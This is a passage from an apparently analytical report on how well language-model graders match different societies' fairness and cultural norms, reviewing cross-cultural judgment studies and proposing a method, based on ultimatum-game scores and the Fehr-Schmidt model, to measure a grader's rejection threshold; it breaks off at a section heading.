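A made-up example shows how both results can hold. Suppose a model rates some behavior at −1.0 when the prompt names no society, and estimates −0.9 for the United States and −0.6 for Chile. In the survey, Americans rate it at −0.2 and Chileans at −0.8. The model's default rating is closer to its estimate for the United States, but closer to the actual rating from Chile.

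These models seem to "have American norms" only in the sense that they answer much as they predict Americans would. Those predictions are partly wrong, so the models don't judge everyday behavior as Americans do, or at least don't match Americans more closely than they match other nationalities. An auditor who compares a grader only with the same model's imitations of different nationalities would miss this error. A grader that isn't told which society's norms to apply could mark down conduct that most people in the United States accept.

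The survey comparison seems to use plain distances, without adjusting for the models' general severity. A severe model will look closer to strict societies, so the United States might rank higher in a comparison of patterns alone. English prompts may also suggest an English-speaking country even when they name none, and the researchers did not try an unconditioned prompt in other languages.

### Simulated answers to an economic survey

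The Global Preference Survey is more relevant to dividing money than everyday manners are, because it measures altruism, trust and reciprocity, as well as patience and willingness to take risks. In one question, respondents say how willing they are to punish someone who treats others unfairly, even at a cost to themselves.

*Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences* reports a simulation of this survey in 74 countries and 42 languages. Eight models, most from OpenAI and none recent, each answered in place of about 70,000 real respondents. Each prompt gave the respondent's demographic traits and location, usually in the local language.

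The models' answers matched those of the individuals modestly but systematically, and they reproduced many of the differences by age, gender and cognitive ability. The match was worse for country averages, which is unusual because averaging normally cancels out individual errors. This is probably because the models' errors within a country tend to go in the same direction. A model that has learned, say, that young people take more risks can use this to predict individuals better than chance almost anywhere, even if it has learned little about how countries differ.

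The match was also better in countries with more developed economies and digital infrastructure, but it did not depend on how many internet users a country had. Telling a grader a person's age and gender might bring its estimates closer to that person's preferences, but telling it the person's country would help less than one would hope.

### Imitating six small-scale societies

In *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja (2025) tried to reproduce the field experiments with "synthetic cultural agents" for the Hadza, Machiguenga, Tsimane, Aché, Orma and Yanomami. A program searched the web for what characterizes each group, collected the pages, and had GPT-4 write a profile covering matters such as kinship, values and economic life. The researchers then gave GPT-3.5 the profile and told it to answer as a representative member of the group. They report that GPT-4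 and Claude 3 Opus gave comparable results.

Each agent played the dictator and ultimatum games with $10, described as a day's earnings. It said yes or no to each possible split, from nothing to the whole sum in steps of 10 percent, rather than naming an offer. The researchers repeated every question 100 times. The table compares the ultimatum results with what people did in the first round of field experiments.

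| Society | Most common offer, people | Offer the agent agreed to most often | Offers of 20% or less refused, people | Offers of 20% refused, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga | 15% | 60% | 1 of 10 | 58% |
| Tsimane | 50% | 60% and 70% | 0 of 5 | 63% |
| Aché | 40% | 60% | 0 of 2 | 71% |
| Orma | 50% | 60% | No such offers | 74% |
| Hadza | 20% | 60% | 9 of 21 | 86% |

The agents resembled each other much more than the societies do. An agent with no profile also agreed most often to offer 60 percent, and it refused almost every offer of half or less. The profiles seem to have made the model somewhat more lenient as a responder, but its behavior was still not close to what people did.

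The agents' pattern of refusals is partly right, since the Hadza agent refused the most low offers and the Machiguenga agent the fewest. Their pattern of offers is wrong, because the Machiguenga agent agreed to offer half the money 56 times out of 100 and the Aché agent 29 times, although real Aché people offered far more than real Machiguenga people did.

González Bonorino and colleagues conclude that the agents' behavior qualitatively resembles people's. They note that the Machiguenga and Tsimane agents acted more selfishly than the Aché agent, as anthropologists would expect. This comparison rests mainly on the dictator game, where the first two agreed to give nothing 20 and 21 times out of 100, and the Aché agent 3 times. But the agents rejected nearly every split in that game. The Tsimane agent accepted the most, and it accepted only 46 of 1,100. A divider has to choose some split, so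 an agent that rejects all of them, including an equal one, hasn't expressed a norm. The prompt's wording may have caused the rejections, since it described each split as an experimenter's proposal to give "at most" a certain amount.

#### Inference or recall

If the agents had matched the field data closely, they might have done so by inferring from a description of Hadza life how Hadza people would treat a low offer. But GPT-3.5 might instead have recalled that Hadza people refused low offers in a famous experiment, since accounts of these games are widely available and probably in its training text. The web pages behind the profiles could also have mentioned the results. A grader that depends on recall would be of little use for the thousands of communities where nobody has run the games.

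The study did not test for recall. The poor match on offers suggests that the agents weren't simply repeating published figures, because a model recalling the Machiguenga's usual offer of 15 percent would be unlikely to offer 60. Recall could still explain the order of the refusals, since the model would only have to reproduce the general finding that the Hadza turn down low offers and the Machiguenga don't.

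Swapping the names on the profiles would help to separate the effect of the name from that of the description. If an agent with the Hadza profile and the Machiguenga name played like the other Machiguenga agents, it would be relying on what the model associates with the name. If it played like the Hadza agents, it would be using the description, provided the description didn't mention the experiments.

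González Bonorino and colleagues say the ideal test is to profile a population that nobody has studied and run the agents before the fieldwork. They know of no field results for the Yanomami in these games. The Yanomami agent refused 92 percent of offers of 20 percent, more than any other agent, and an experiment with Yanomami people could test that prediction.

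## Whether graders agree with people from different countries

A model can misjudge how Ghana's norms differ from Germany's and still reach the verdict that most Ghanaians would reach on a particular transcript. Researchers can test directly whether verdicts match by having graders and people from several countries judge the same material.

### AI conduct judged in twelve countries

Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026), in *CuBEs*, compared judgments of AI systems' behavior. They hired 60 crowd workers, five from each of 12 countries, including Nigeria, Pakistan, France and the United States. Each worker read 31 short dialogues or excerpts, which gave 1,860 labels. The excerpts covered six kinds of misconduct, such as stereotyping a group or encouraging a user's delusions, and the workers judged whether the AI had shown the behavior fully, partly or not at all.

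The excerpts covered 11 borderline questions. One was whether an AI that helps with a practical task also validates the belief behind it. In the Philippine version, a user suspects *usog*, a folk explanation for illness. The AI names medical causes first but agrees to record the visit the user suspects alongside the symptoms.

Only one of the 11 questions drew the same majority answer in all 12 countries. Ayad and colleagues count four that drew opposite answers, but they also report that eight questions drew all three answers, which would mean at least eight had a "yes" majority in one country and a "no" majority in another. Majorities in Pakistan, the Philippines and Nigeria found stereotyping where the other countries' majorities saw it only partly or not at all.

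Four models then judged the same excerpts. The researchers measured agreement with *kappa*, which is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. They used a weighted version, which treats "yes" against "partially" as a smaller disagreement than "yes" against "no". Kappa with the majority answers was 0.633 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.631 for Gemini 3 Flash.

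It is hard to tell from a kappa alone whether a grader did well. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) follows a convention that calls its grader's kappa of 0.71 "substantial", but it is more useful to compare that figure with the agreement among people. People in the study agreed with one another at 0.76, so the grader agreed with them nearly as well as they agreed with each other.

### When people in a country disagree

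In the study by Ayad and colleagues, agreement among annotators from the same country was highest in Nigeria (0.54) and Egypt (0.52) and lowest in India (0.13) and France (0.10). All four graders agreed most with the majority in the countries where annotators agreed most with each other. A grader's low agreement with a country may therefore mean that people there dispute the norm, and not only that the grader is biased against that country.

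Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a grader always gives the one that most people in a country would give. In a country where 90 percent of people hold the majority view, the majority answer among five randomly chosen people will match the grader's 99 percent of the time. In a country where only 60 percent hold it, the two will match 68 percent of the time. The grader would appear much more accurate for the first country, although it gives the majority view in both.

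Comparing a grader with a majority also makes it look better than comparing it with individuals. The graders' agreement with the majority was 0.63, while the annotators' overall agreement with each other was only 0.28. A majority of five smooths out individual quirks, so the gap doesn't show that the graders understood these countries better than the people who live there.

Annotators can have a low kappa even when they usually agree. Two people who each answer "no" nine times out of ten would agree 82 percent of the time by chance, so if they actually agree 84 percent of the time, their kappa is only 0.11. The French annotators may have had a low kappa because they were divided or because they mostly gave the same answer.

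#### Evidence that disagreement isn't the whole explanation

In *Toward Cultural Alignment*, Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026) asked 19 people from five African communities to score illustrated AI-written stories about living with diabetes. They rated how well each story fit the community's way of life on a scale from 0 to 100. Five graders used the same scale.

| Community | Agreement among people | Graders' correlation with people |
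|---|---|---|
| Hausa (Nigeria) | 0.81 | 0.67 to 0.80 |
| Luo (Kenya) | 0.60 to 0.63 | 0.82 to 0.89 |
| Kikuyu (Kenya) | 0.60 to 0.63 | 0.50 to 0.64 |
| AmaXhosa (South Africa) | 0.60 to 0.63 | 0.26 to 0.40 |
| Xichangana (Mozambique) | 0.33 | 0.39 to 0.51 |

Luo raters agreed with one another about as well as AmaXhosa raters did, but the graders closely tracked only the Luo scores. Disagreement over norms within the communities can't explain that difference, though the two communities rated different stories, and only about 40 each. Xichangana raters had low agreement because they gave nearly every story a poor score, 24.5 on average, and differed only on the details. The graders scored the same stories 35 to 45 points higher, so they missed a judgment that the raters largely shared.

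Another way to account for disagreement among people is to divide how often graders agree with people by how often people agree with each other. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), which used answers to cultural questions, this ratio was 88 percent for the quality of the answer but only 58 and 66 percent for two more subjective criteria. Even with this adjustment, graders fell further short of human agreement on the subjective criteria.

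A grader can also agree with people about as much as they agree with each other and still make different mistakes. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) had a grader and people sort chatbots' replies to users who disagreed with the chatbots. The grader agreed with people at 0.52 on what happened to the disputed claim, and people agreed with each other at 0.54. But when both people chose the same one of four categories, the grader matched them only 45 percent of the time. When the researchers merged the categories into two, keeping or dropping the claim, it matched them 85 percent of the time.

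#### Limits of the twelve-country comparison

With five people per country, a majority could reverse if one person changed their mind. Checks with one person per country, as in *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), can't detect disagreement within a country.

A larger problem is that the annotators from each country judged different excerpts, because Ayad and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write versions set in each country. The graders may have agreed with the Nigerian annotators because the Nigerian excerpts were clearer, and annotators from different countries may have reached opposite verdicts because they read about different conduct. Claude also wrote a reason for each possible answer, which may have steered both the annotators and the graders. Everything was in English, and none of the six behaviors concerned fair division.

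### Finding cultural errors

The annotators and graders in *CuBEs* knew which behavior to look for, but a grader reading a long negotiation has to notice a problem before judging it.

*JuICE* (2026) tests this with 1,050 AI-written stories, ideas and pieces of advice for the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. For each text, two native speakers from a group of 44 marked whatever seemed culturally or linguistically wrong, and two models did the same. People then checked the marks, and a passage counted as an error only if all its checkers agreed. This left 7,470 errors. Some were mistakes of fact or grammar, while others were subtler, such as a story that treats the scent of jasmine as peaceful when Indonesian readers associate it with spirits and death.

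Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the ten main graders. It found 55 percent of the errors, and 46 percent of the passages it flagged were errors, for a combined score (F1) of 0.51 out of 1. Earlier Google and OpenAI models had helped find the errors, so the researchers also looked separately at the errors that people had found. No grader found more than 48 percent of these.

The six best graders found 38 to 69 percent of factual errors about a culture but only 19 to 31 percent of cases where a text left out essential cultural context. These misses are hard to attribute to disagreement about norms, because the dataset excludes errors that the checkers disputed. However, the checkers only had to confirm errors that someone had already pointed out, and a native speaker reading alone would probably have missed some of them too.

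People also disagreed more where the errors were subtler. In the American texts, 70 percent of the errors they found were subtle, and a second annotator confirmed 64 percent of those the first had marked. In the Bengali texts, 36 percent were subtle, and the second annotator confirmed 87 percent. Texts for Bangladesh contained 1,734 errors when written in Bengali and 815 when written in English, and language mistakes made up a much larger share in Bengali.

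When graders only had to say whether a sentence contained an error, Claude Opus 4.7 was right 85 percent of the time but caught just 24 percent of the faulty sentences. This was possible because most sentences had no errors. If unfair moves in negotiations are rare, a grader could likewise be accurate overall while missing most of them.

Giving Gemma 4, a Google model, definitions and examples of each error type raised the share of errors it found from 34 to 39 percent, but lowered the share of its flags that were correct from 60 to 52 percent. When the examples covered only plain errors, it found fewer errors in four of the five subtle categories. A rubric that lists only easily checked violations might likewise draw a grader's attention away from other violations.

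### Images that Americans and Chinese people rate differently

Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Jury Duty*, gave people from two countries the same material, which avoids the problem of different excerpts. They generated 626 images of food, clothing and buildings, half with American and half with Chinese subjects, and wrote a question about each to be answered with a rating from 1 to 5. Some cases involved convenience-store food, which Americans tend to associate with low quality and Chinese people with fresh, reliable meals.

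Five American and five Chinese annotators rated every image. Each group was internally consistent (reliability of 0.86 and 0.74), but the two groups' ratings had a correlation of −0.12 and differed by 1.77 points on average. Both groups recognized which culture an image showed, so their disagreement was about how to evaluate it. Averaging all ten ratings would have hidden this disagreement. If the American annotators rate a meal 2 and the Chinese annotators rate it 4, a grader that gives it 3 matches the average but agrees with neither group.

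Six graders, three from American and three from Chinese developers, rated the same images. The table shows by how many points their ratings differed from each group's.

| Images | Distance from Americans | Distance from Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| American | 0.87 | 1.10 |
| Chinese | 1.83 | 0.94 |
| All | 1.37 | 1.03 |

Much of the graders' apparent agreement with Chinese tastes comes from how rarely they give low scores. Only 6 to 16 percent of their ratings were 1 or 2. The researchers had chosen many of the images to divide the groups, and the Chinese group gave most of these higher ratings. A grader that always answered 4 would therefore come closer to the Chinese group, even though its answers would not reflect Chinese taste.

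Another comparison suggests the opposite. Americans rated the American images 2.20 points higher than the Chinese ones on average, while the Chinese group rated the American images 0.85 points lower. The graders, like the Americans, preferred the American images, but by only 0.16 points.

#### Personas, languages and examples

Lee and colleagues tried several ways to move the graders toward one group. Telling a grader to answer as an American or a Chinese person had some effect, but only Llama 4 Scout came closer to the Americans on Chinese images. Switching between English and Chinese prompts made little difference. Showing the graders five rated images first moved them further toward the Chinese group, even when the ratings came from Americans. The developer's country made a difference of only about 0.1 points.

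Lee and colleagues conclude that the graders have a cultural leaning beyond their reluctance to give low scores, because the leaning persisted when American personas partly corrected that reluctance. But the correction was too small to confirm this. Even with the strongest American persona, graders gave a 1 or 2 to only 22 to 27 percent of the images that Americans had rated that low. The annotators were also few, young and familiar with both cultures, which probably made the two groups more alike. A smaller test with real photographs found a weaker version of the same pattern.

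### Social rules in film plots

Liu, Samir and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?*, asked people and GPT-4o to state norms instead of rating conduct. They used English Wikipedia summaries of 80 films, 20 each from China, India, Iran and the United States. People from each country read summaries of its films and wrote the social rules the plots brought to mind, such as that it is immoral to have an affair while married. GPT-4o wrote rules for the same plots, and five other people from that country rated each rule.

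GPT-4o's rules averaged at least 3.8 out of 5 for accuracy in every country. They were rated significantly lower than the human-written rules only for China, by 0.2 points. But raters found them less specific to the culture, so some of the high ratings may come from rules that hold almost anywhere. "It is good to share fairly" would probably be rated accurate in all four countries, but it doesn't specify whether 30 out of 100 is a fair share.

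Adding a cultural background to the prompt made no significant difference to the rules, perhaps because the plots already revealed the country. The background mattered more when GPT-4o rated rules itself. Its ratings without a persona were closest to those it gave as an American and furthest from those it gave as a Chinese person. Like the similar finding in the study of 90 societies, this result compares a model only with its own imitations of people from different cultures.

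The imitations could also make a country seem more united than it is. Iranian annotators disagreed considerably about whether their society discourages young bachelors from living alone, but GPT-4o predicted that most Iranians would strongly agree. Chinese annotators moderately agreed that it is bad to work all the time, but GPT-4o most often disagreed when answering as a Chinese person. Liu and colleagues chose both rules for their connection to stereotypes, so these examples don't show how common such errors are. Many of the annotators lived in English-speaking countries.

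Changing the language doesn't reliably fix this either. In *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), the models' moral judgments did not consistently follow the values of the language's speakers.

### From etiquette and images to offers

None of these studies had people and graders judge a division of money. Their findings about disagreement are probably the ones that apply best to dividing money, because people within one society also differed greatly over money in the field experiments.

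The direction of the graders' errors is much less likely to carry over. The graders were too generous with images, but the models in *Mind the Gesture* (2025) labeled too many gestures offensive, and most models that judged unequal divisions were stricter than people. A developer can't assume that a grader lenient about food will also be lenient about a stingy offer.

Grading an offer may be easier in some ways, because a share of 30 percent is the same number in every country and a transcript can state facts the grader would otherwise have to imagine. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) found that a model's moral ratings varied most across nine languages when a story only implied how institutions worked, and much less when it described this explicitly. Agreement can also be fairly high when the norm is written down. In *The Culture Within* (2026), people and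 two graders judged whether responses followed a documented norm, with kappas of 0.72 and 0.73.

The subtle errors in *JuICE* may be the closest parallel to the difficulty of grading offers. The Au and Gnau may have refused large offers because of local gift customs, but a transcript would show only the amounts and the replies. A grader that misses what jasmine means in an Indonesian story could just as easily miss what a generous offer means in a Papua New Guinean village, and give the person who refuses it a low score.

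## How to measure a grader's fairness norm with economic games

A developer can measure a grader's fairness norm by having it score ultimatum games that differ only in the offer and the reply, then finding the lowest offer at which it scores acceptance above refusal. No published study appears to have done this and compared the result with data from many societies, but most parts of the method have been used in experiments where models played the games or people rated them. Han and colleagues had models judge their own share of a pirates' treasure. They call for tests with impartial observers, which is the role a grader has.

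### From scores to a rejection threshold

The developer writes a short transcript in which one player offers another a share of 100 units and the other accepts or rejects it. Eleven offers, from 0 to 100 in steps of 10, with two replies each, make 22 transcripts. The grader scores each one separately, with the instructions it would have in training. For each offer *x*, the developer then calculates

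$$D(x) = \text{score}(\text{accept } x) - \text{score}(\text{reject } x)$$

Training with this grader pushes an agent toward rejecting offers where *D* is negative and accepting offers where *D* is positive. The grader's implied rejection threshold is the offer at which *D* turns positive. The scores below are made up.

| Offer | Score for accepting | Score for rejecting | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
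| 10 | 3.0 | 7.5 | −4.5 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 6.5 | −2.5 |
| 30 | 5.0 | 6.0 | −1.0 |
| 40 | 6.5 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 7.0 |

*D* crosses zero between 30 and 40, and interpolating linearly between those two points gives a threshold of 34. Testing more offers between 30 and 40 would locate the threshold more exactly.

Subtracting the scores removes the effect of a grader's general severity, since taking two points off everything leaves *D* unchanged. The method also suits reward models, where only the gap between scores is meaningful. If a grader answers only yes or no, the developer can repeat each question and use the share of approvals as the score.

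The offers should go up to 100 because *D* can cross zero more than once. Many Au and Gnau players refused very large offers. If a grader rated such refusals favorably, its *D* would be negative at both ends of the range and positive in the middle.

The developer also has to choose the offers rather than let another model make them. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026), twelve small open models played the ultimatum game, each against copies of itself. Seven of the nine models in the original design never received an offer between 30 and 40, the range that mattered most for the study. Bin Tareaf therefore gave every responder the same nine offers, from 10 to 50, twenty times each. One model accepted everything, and two rejected nearly everything. A grader might likewise have no threshold, and its average score would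 not show this.

### The threshold in the Fehr-Schmidt model

Economists often summarize a player's sense of fairness with one or two numbers. In 1999, Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed a formula for *inequity aversion*, the willingness to give up money to avoid having less, or more, than another person. The value of an outcome to a player who gets *x* while the other gets *y* is

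$$U = x - a \cdot \max(y - x, 0) - b \cdot \max(x - y, 0)$$

The number *a* measures how much the player dislikes having less, and *b* how much they dislike having more. Fehr and Schmidt assume that *b* is at least 0, below 1 and no larger than *a*, because people generally mind being behind more than being ahead.

Suppose a proposer offers a share *s* below half. The responder would get *s* and the proposer 1 − *s*, so the responder would be behind by 1 − 2*s*. Accepting is worth *s* − *a*(1 − 2*s*) and rejecting is worth 0, since both players then get nothing. The responder accepts when

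$$s - a(1 - 2s) \ge 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad s \ge \frac{a}{1 + 2a}$$

An offer of 30 out of 100 leaves the responder 40 behind the proposer. If *a* is 1, accepting is worth 30 − 40 = −10, so the responder rejects. If *a* is 0.5, accepting is worth 30 − 20 = 10, so the responder accepts.

| *a* | Rejection threshold |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 25% |
| 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 40% |
| 4 | 44% |

As *a* grows, the threshold approaches one half but never reaches it. Solving for *a* gives *a* = *s*/(1 − 2*s*), so the grader in the first table, with a threshold of 34 percent, has an *a* of about 1.06.

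This conversion is unstable for strict graders because a small error in the threshold produces a large error in *a*. A threshold of 45 percent gives an *a* of 4.5, while one of 49 percent gives 24.5. Several models punished strangers for keeping 16 points out of 30. If they applied the same cutoff to responders, their *a* would have to exceed 7, while the highest value that Fehr and Schmidt assume for people is 4. For such graders, it is better to report the threshold itself.

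Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, made this conversion for Gemma-7B, a small Google model that played the game with sums from 2 to 10. They took the lowest offer that the model accepted more than half the time and estimated an *a* of about 0.45. That value implies rejecting offers below about 24 percent of the sum, yet they also report that Gemma accepted practically any positive offer. A player who accepts 1 out of 10 can have an *a* of at most 0.125.

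The small sums probably explain the mismatch. The smallest positive whole-number offer is a third of the total when the sum is 3 and half when it is 2, so these games can't measure a low threshold. A sum of 100 avoids this problem.

### Norms that the model cannot describe

When a responder gets more than half, *a* drops out of the formula. The responder is ahead by 2*s* − 1, so accepting is worth *s* − *b*(2*s* − 1), and the responder rejects only if

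$$b > \frac{s}{2s - 1}$$

Rejecting an offer of 60 percent requires a *b* above 3, rejecting 80 percent requires one above 1.33, and rejecting the whole sum requires one above 1. All of these are outside the model's usual range. Fehr and Schmidt exclude values of 1 or more because they consider it very implausible that someone would throw away a dollar just to shrink their own lead by a dollar.

No value of *a* can therefore account for the Au and Gnau players who refused offers of more than half. Allowing a larger *b* doesn't help much, because if *b* still can't exceed *a*, a person who rejects an offer of 60 percent must have an *a* above 3 and so must also reject every offer below 43 percent. The formula can't describe someone who is wary of large gifts but content with small ones.

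The formula also can't describe the wealthier user in the experiments by Kwon and colleagues, who refuses anything below 60 percent. That user turns down an equal split, but the formula gives an equal split a value of half the amount being divided, whatever *a* and *b* are.

This difficulty arises because the formula uses an equal split as its reference point. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that people judge fairness against a reference outcome, which depends on whom they compare themselves with. Equality is a natural reference in a laboratory, where strangers enter as equals and get their roles at random. If people in another society consider a quarter of the sum the receiver's fair share, a low *a* would match the offers they accept but wrongly imply that they tolerate unfairness.

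The value of *a* varies from person to person, even within one ordinary population. To fit the ultimatum experiments available at the time, Fehr and Schmidt assume that 30 percent of people have an *a* of 0, 30 percent have 0.5, 30 percent have 1 and 10 percent have 4. A developer should therefore keep the whole curve *D* and treat *a* as a convenient summary of its lower half.

### What a mismatched threshold costs

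Suppose an agent bargains for someone in a place where people readily accept a quarter of the sum. Five counterparts each offer the agent a share of 100 units.

| Offer | Agent trained to a 20% threshold | Agent trained to a 40% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Rejects | Rejects |
| 25 | Accepts | Rejects |
| 25 | Accepts | Rejects |
| 30 | Accepts | Rejects |
| 50 | Accepts | Accepts |
| Agent's earnings | 130 | 50 |
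| Counterparts' earnings | 270 | 50 |
| Failed deals | 1 | 4 |

The person the agent works for loses 80 units, and the counterparts together lose 220. The two thresholds correspond to an *a* of one third and an *a* of 2, both ordinary values among students. A test in a stricter society would detect no defect in the agent with the higher threshold.

The example assumes that every offer is final. If two of the four rejected counterparts came back with offers of 40, the stricter agent would also earn 130, and if three did, it would earn 170. A high threshold can therefore benefit the agent's user when the other side adapts, but the other side then gives up a division it considered normal.

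### Comparing the grader with people

A developer can compare the grader's verdicts with results from the second round of field experiments, which give the share of people in each population who would accept each offer. But people in the same population disagree, so a grader that gives one verdict per offer can't match all of them.

A fair baseline is how often two people from the same society would disagree. If a share *h* of people accept an offer, two randomly chosen people make different choices with probability 2*h*(1 − *h*). The table applies this to a grader with a threshold of 34 percent. Society A has the mix of people that Fehr and Schmidt assume, and society B is invented.

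| Offer | A: would accept | A: disagree with grader | A: two people disagree | B: would accept | B: disagree with grader | B: two people disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 30% | 42% | 90% | 90% | 18% |
| 20 | 30% | 30% | 42% | 95% | 95% | 9.5% |
| 30 | 60% | 60% | 48% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 40 | 90% | 10% | 18% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 50 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | | 26% | 30% | | 57% | 5.5% |

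In A, the grader disagrees with people slightly less often than they disagree with one another, so it would be hard to call its norm foreign there, but in B it contradicts a view that almost everyone shares. Small field samples make these comparisons less precise. If half of 30 responders accept an offer, the margin of error on that share is about 18 percentage points.

A grader's results also have to be compared with those of particular societies, not "humans" in general. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025), which tests models in the ultimatum game, acknowledges that its human norm comes mostly from studies of Western populations. Bin Tareaf likewise notes that a model matching all the study's human benchmarks would match only a narrow slice of humanity.

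#### Approval ratings

A person may think it right to refuse an offer of 30 and still accept it, because refusing means giving up money, while a grader gives up nothing. So even a grader that matched what people approve of would tend to have a higher threshold than their choices show. The developer needs people's ratings as well as their choices to tell whether a grader's higher threshold reflects a stricter norm or just this difference.

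*Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (Krupka and Weber, 2013) introduced a way to measure social norms. Participants read about a situation and rate every possible action as very inappropriate, somewhat inappropriate, somewhat appropriate or very appropriate. The researchers score these ratings as −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1. At the end, they pick one action at random and pay a bonus of $5 or $10 to everyone whose rating of it matches the most common one in the session. This rewards participants for reporting what they think the group believes instead of their own opinion. The researchers left out a neutral answer because participants might all choose it just to match.

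Krupka and Weber tried this with 199 people in Pittsburgh and Michigan, using two versions of the dictator game that allow the same final divisions. In one version, the divider starts with $10 and can give some away. In the other, both players start with $5 and the divider can give or take.

| Divider and recipient end with | Average rating, divider starts with $10 | Average rating, both start with $5 |
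|---|---|---|
| $10 and $0 | −0.80 | −0.90 |
| $8 and $2 | −0.44 | −0.67 |
| $6 and $4 | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| $5 and $5 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| $4 and $6 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| $0 and $10 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

Participants mildly approved of giving $4 and mildly disapproved of taking $1, though both actions leave the divider with $6. A transcript for a grader therefore has to show who held the money at the start.

Average ratings can also hide disagreement among participants. For example, 43 percent of participants rated it very appropriate for the divider to give away all $10, while 26 percent rated it very inappropriate.

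To apply the method to the ultimatum game, a researcher would have people in each society rate both accepting and rejecting every offer. Subtracting one average rating from the other for each offer gives a human version of *D*. Its units differ from the grader's, but the offers at which the two curves cross zero are directly comparable.

Half of the needed ratings exist, but only for the United States. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) had 1,505 people there rate how appropriate it is to reject each offer from 0 to 10, but they did not collect ratings of accepting.

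The study mainly tested whether it matters if a player is a language model acting for a person. Participants rated a model's rejections about the same as a person's, but they found it more appropriate for a person to reject offers of 6 to 10 when a model had made them. The transcripts should therefore also state whether each player is a person or an AI.

A grader judges from outside the game, while the people who provide the ratings might judge as players. This difference may not matter much. In a later paper with the same main title, *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014) collected ratings separately from dividers, recipients and uninvolved third parties, and found that the norms were stable across the three groups.

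A more serious limit is that the bonus rewards people for predicting the most common answer, so people with a less common norm have a reason to hide it. The spread of actual choices is a check on how large that minority might be.

### Punishment, merit and luck

The same procedure works for other games. The developer holds everything constant except one feature, and compares the scores for two possible actions.

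| Person whose action the grader scores | What varies | Actions to compare | Existing human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer of a division | Share the divider gives, from 0 to 50% | Paying to punish the divider, or not | Adults in 15 populations |
| Group member who gave 10 of 20 tokens | Tokens another member gave, from 0 to 20 | Paying to punish that member, or not | Students in 16 cities |
| Spectator of two workers' pay | Whether luck or merit caused the gap | Leaving the pay unequal, or equalizing it | National samples in 60 countries |

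A developer can't skip the observer's game by reusing the threshold from the ultimatum game. The Fehr-Schmidt formula does connect the two games for players. With three players, it averages the dislike of being behind or ahead over the other two. Suppose a divider keeps all 10 units, an observer has 5, and the observer can pay 1 to take 3 from the divider. The observer's options are worth

$$U_{\text{punish}} = 4 - 1.5a - 2b \qquad U_{\text{do nothing}} = 5 - 2.5a - 2.5b$$

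so the observer punishes if *a* + *b*/2 is greater than 1. But this observer acts only to improve their own position relative to the others, because the formula ignores inequality between other people. A grader has no money and so no position to improve, which means that the formula has no implications for how it should score the observer.

For the group game, the developer would look at antisocial punishment, which is punishment of someone who gave 10 tokens or more. Ordinary values of *a* and *b* can't explain it, because the punisher already has at least as much money as the target and pays to widen the gap. Explaining it would take a negative *b*, which means the person enjoys being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt believe such people exist but leave them out because they hardly affect the games in their paper. If a grader approves of antisocial punishment, the developer would have to compare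 its ratings with people's ratings, because the data from the 16 cities show only what students did.

The test of luck and merit can reveal more about a grader than it did about people, because each person saw only one version and a developer can give one grader both in separate sessions. If the grader approves of unequal pay in both, it is applying the libertarian view, and if it approves only when the better worker earned more, it is applying the meritocratic one. A third version that doesn't mention the cause of the unequal pay would show what the grader assumes when a transcript leaves it out.

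### Ruling out other explanations

The ultimatum game is famous, so a model may repeat text about it from its training data. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models rejected more unfair offers after prompts that induced sadness or disgust, as people do. The paper suggests that the models were so consistent because their training data cover the human findings well.

A new cover story, such as two neighbors dividing the payment for a shared field, helps disguise the game. Changing the payoffs is a stronger control. Bin Tareaf gave responders 40 points whenever they rejected an offer, which made it profitable to reject anything lower. Of the twelve models, only the one trained for reasoning moved its threshold to 40. Another rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which earned it fewer points than rejecting them and kept its threshold near the point where people usually refuse.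 The models' answers about whether they recognized the game didn't predict how they played, so asking them can't replace testing with disguised versions.

A developer could change a grader's transcripts in the same way. If the grader's threshold stays at 34 even when the responder is guaranteed 40 elsewhere, the grader is probably reacting to the familiar form of the game rather than to what is at stake.

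#### Wording

One wording of a game isn't enough to establish a threshold. In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) wrote 40 descriptions of each of seven economic games without changing the payoffs. They used some of the descriptions to fit an equation that predicts a model's choices from the payoffs, then tested it on another description. They compared it with an equation fitted directly to that other description, on a scale where 0 means the two equations performed identically and 1 is the largest possible difference.

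The average difference was 0.05 for choices between lotteries, but 0.48 for the ultimatum game and 0.53 for the dictator game. The fairness games were thus among the least stable. Telling the models to reason step by step made their behavior more stable on average but less stable in the ultimatum game. These models were playing the games, not grading, and most were small, so a leading model used as a grader may be more stable. A developer should still write many versions, report how much the threshold varies between them, and use the same reasoning instructions in the test as in training.

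The order of the options can also affect a model's choices. When Bin Tareaf swapped the order of two actions in a different game, one model's cooperation rate fell by 58 percentage points, so half of the transcripts should mention accepting first and half rejecting first. Extra questions also need a control. In their experiment on punishing strangers, Liu and colleagues had some participants answer a math question instead of reporting their emotions, which separates the effect of thinking about emotion from the effect of answering any question.

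The basic test takes 4,400 scores (22 transcripts × 40 wordings × 5 repetitions), far fewer than are needed to train an agent.

#### Country and language

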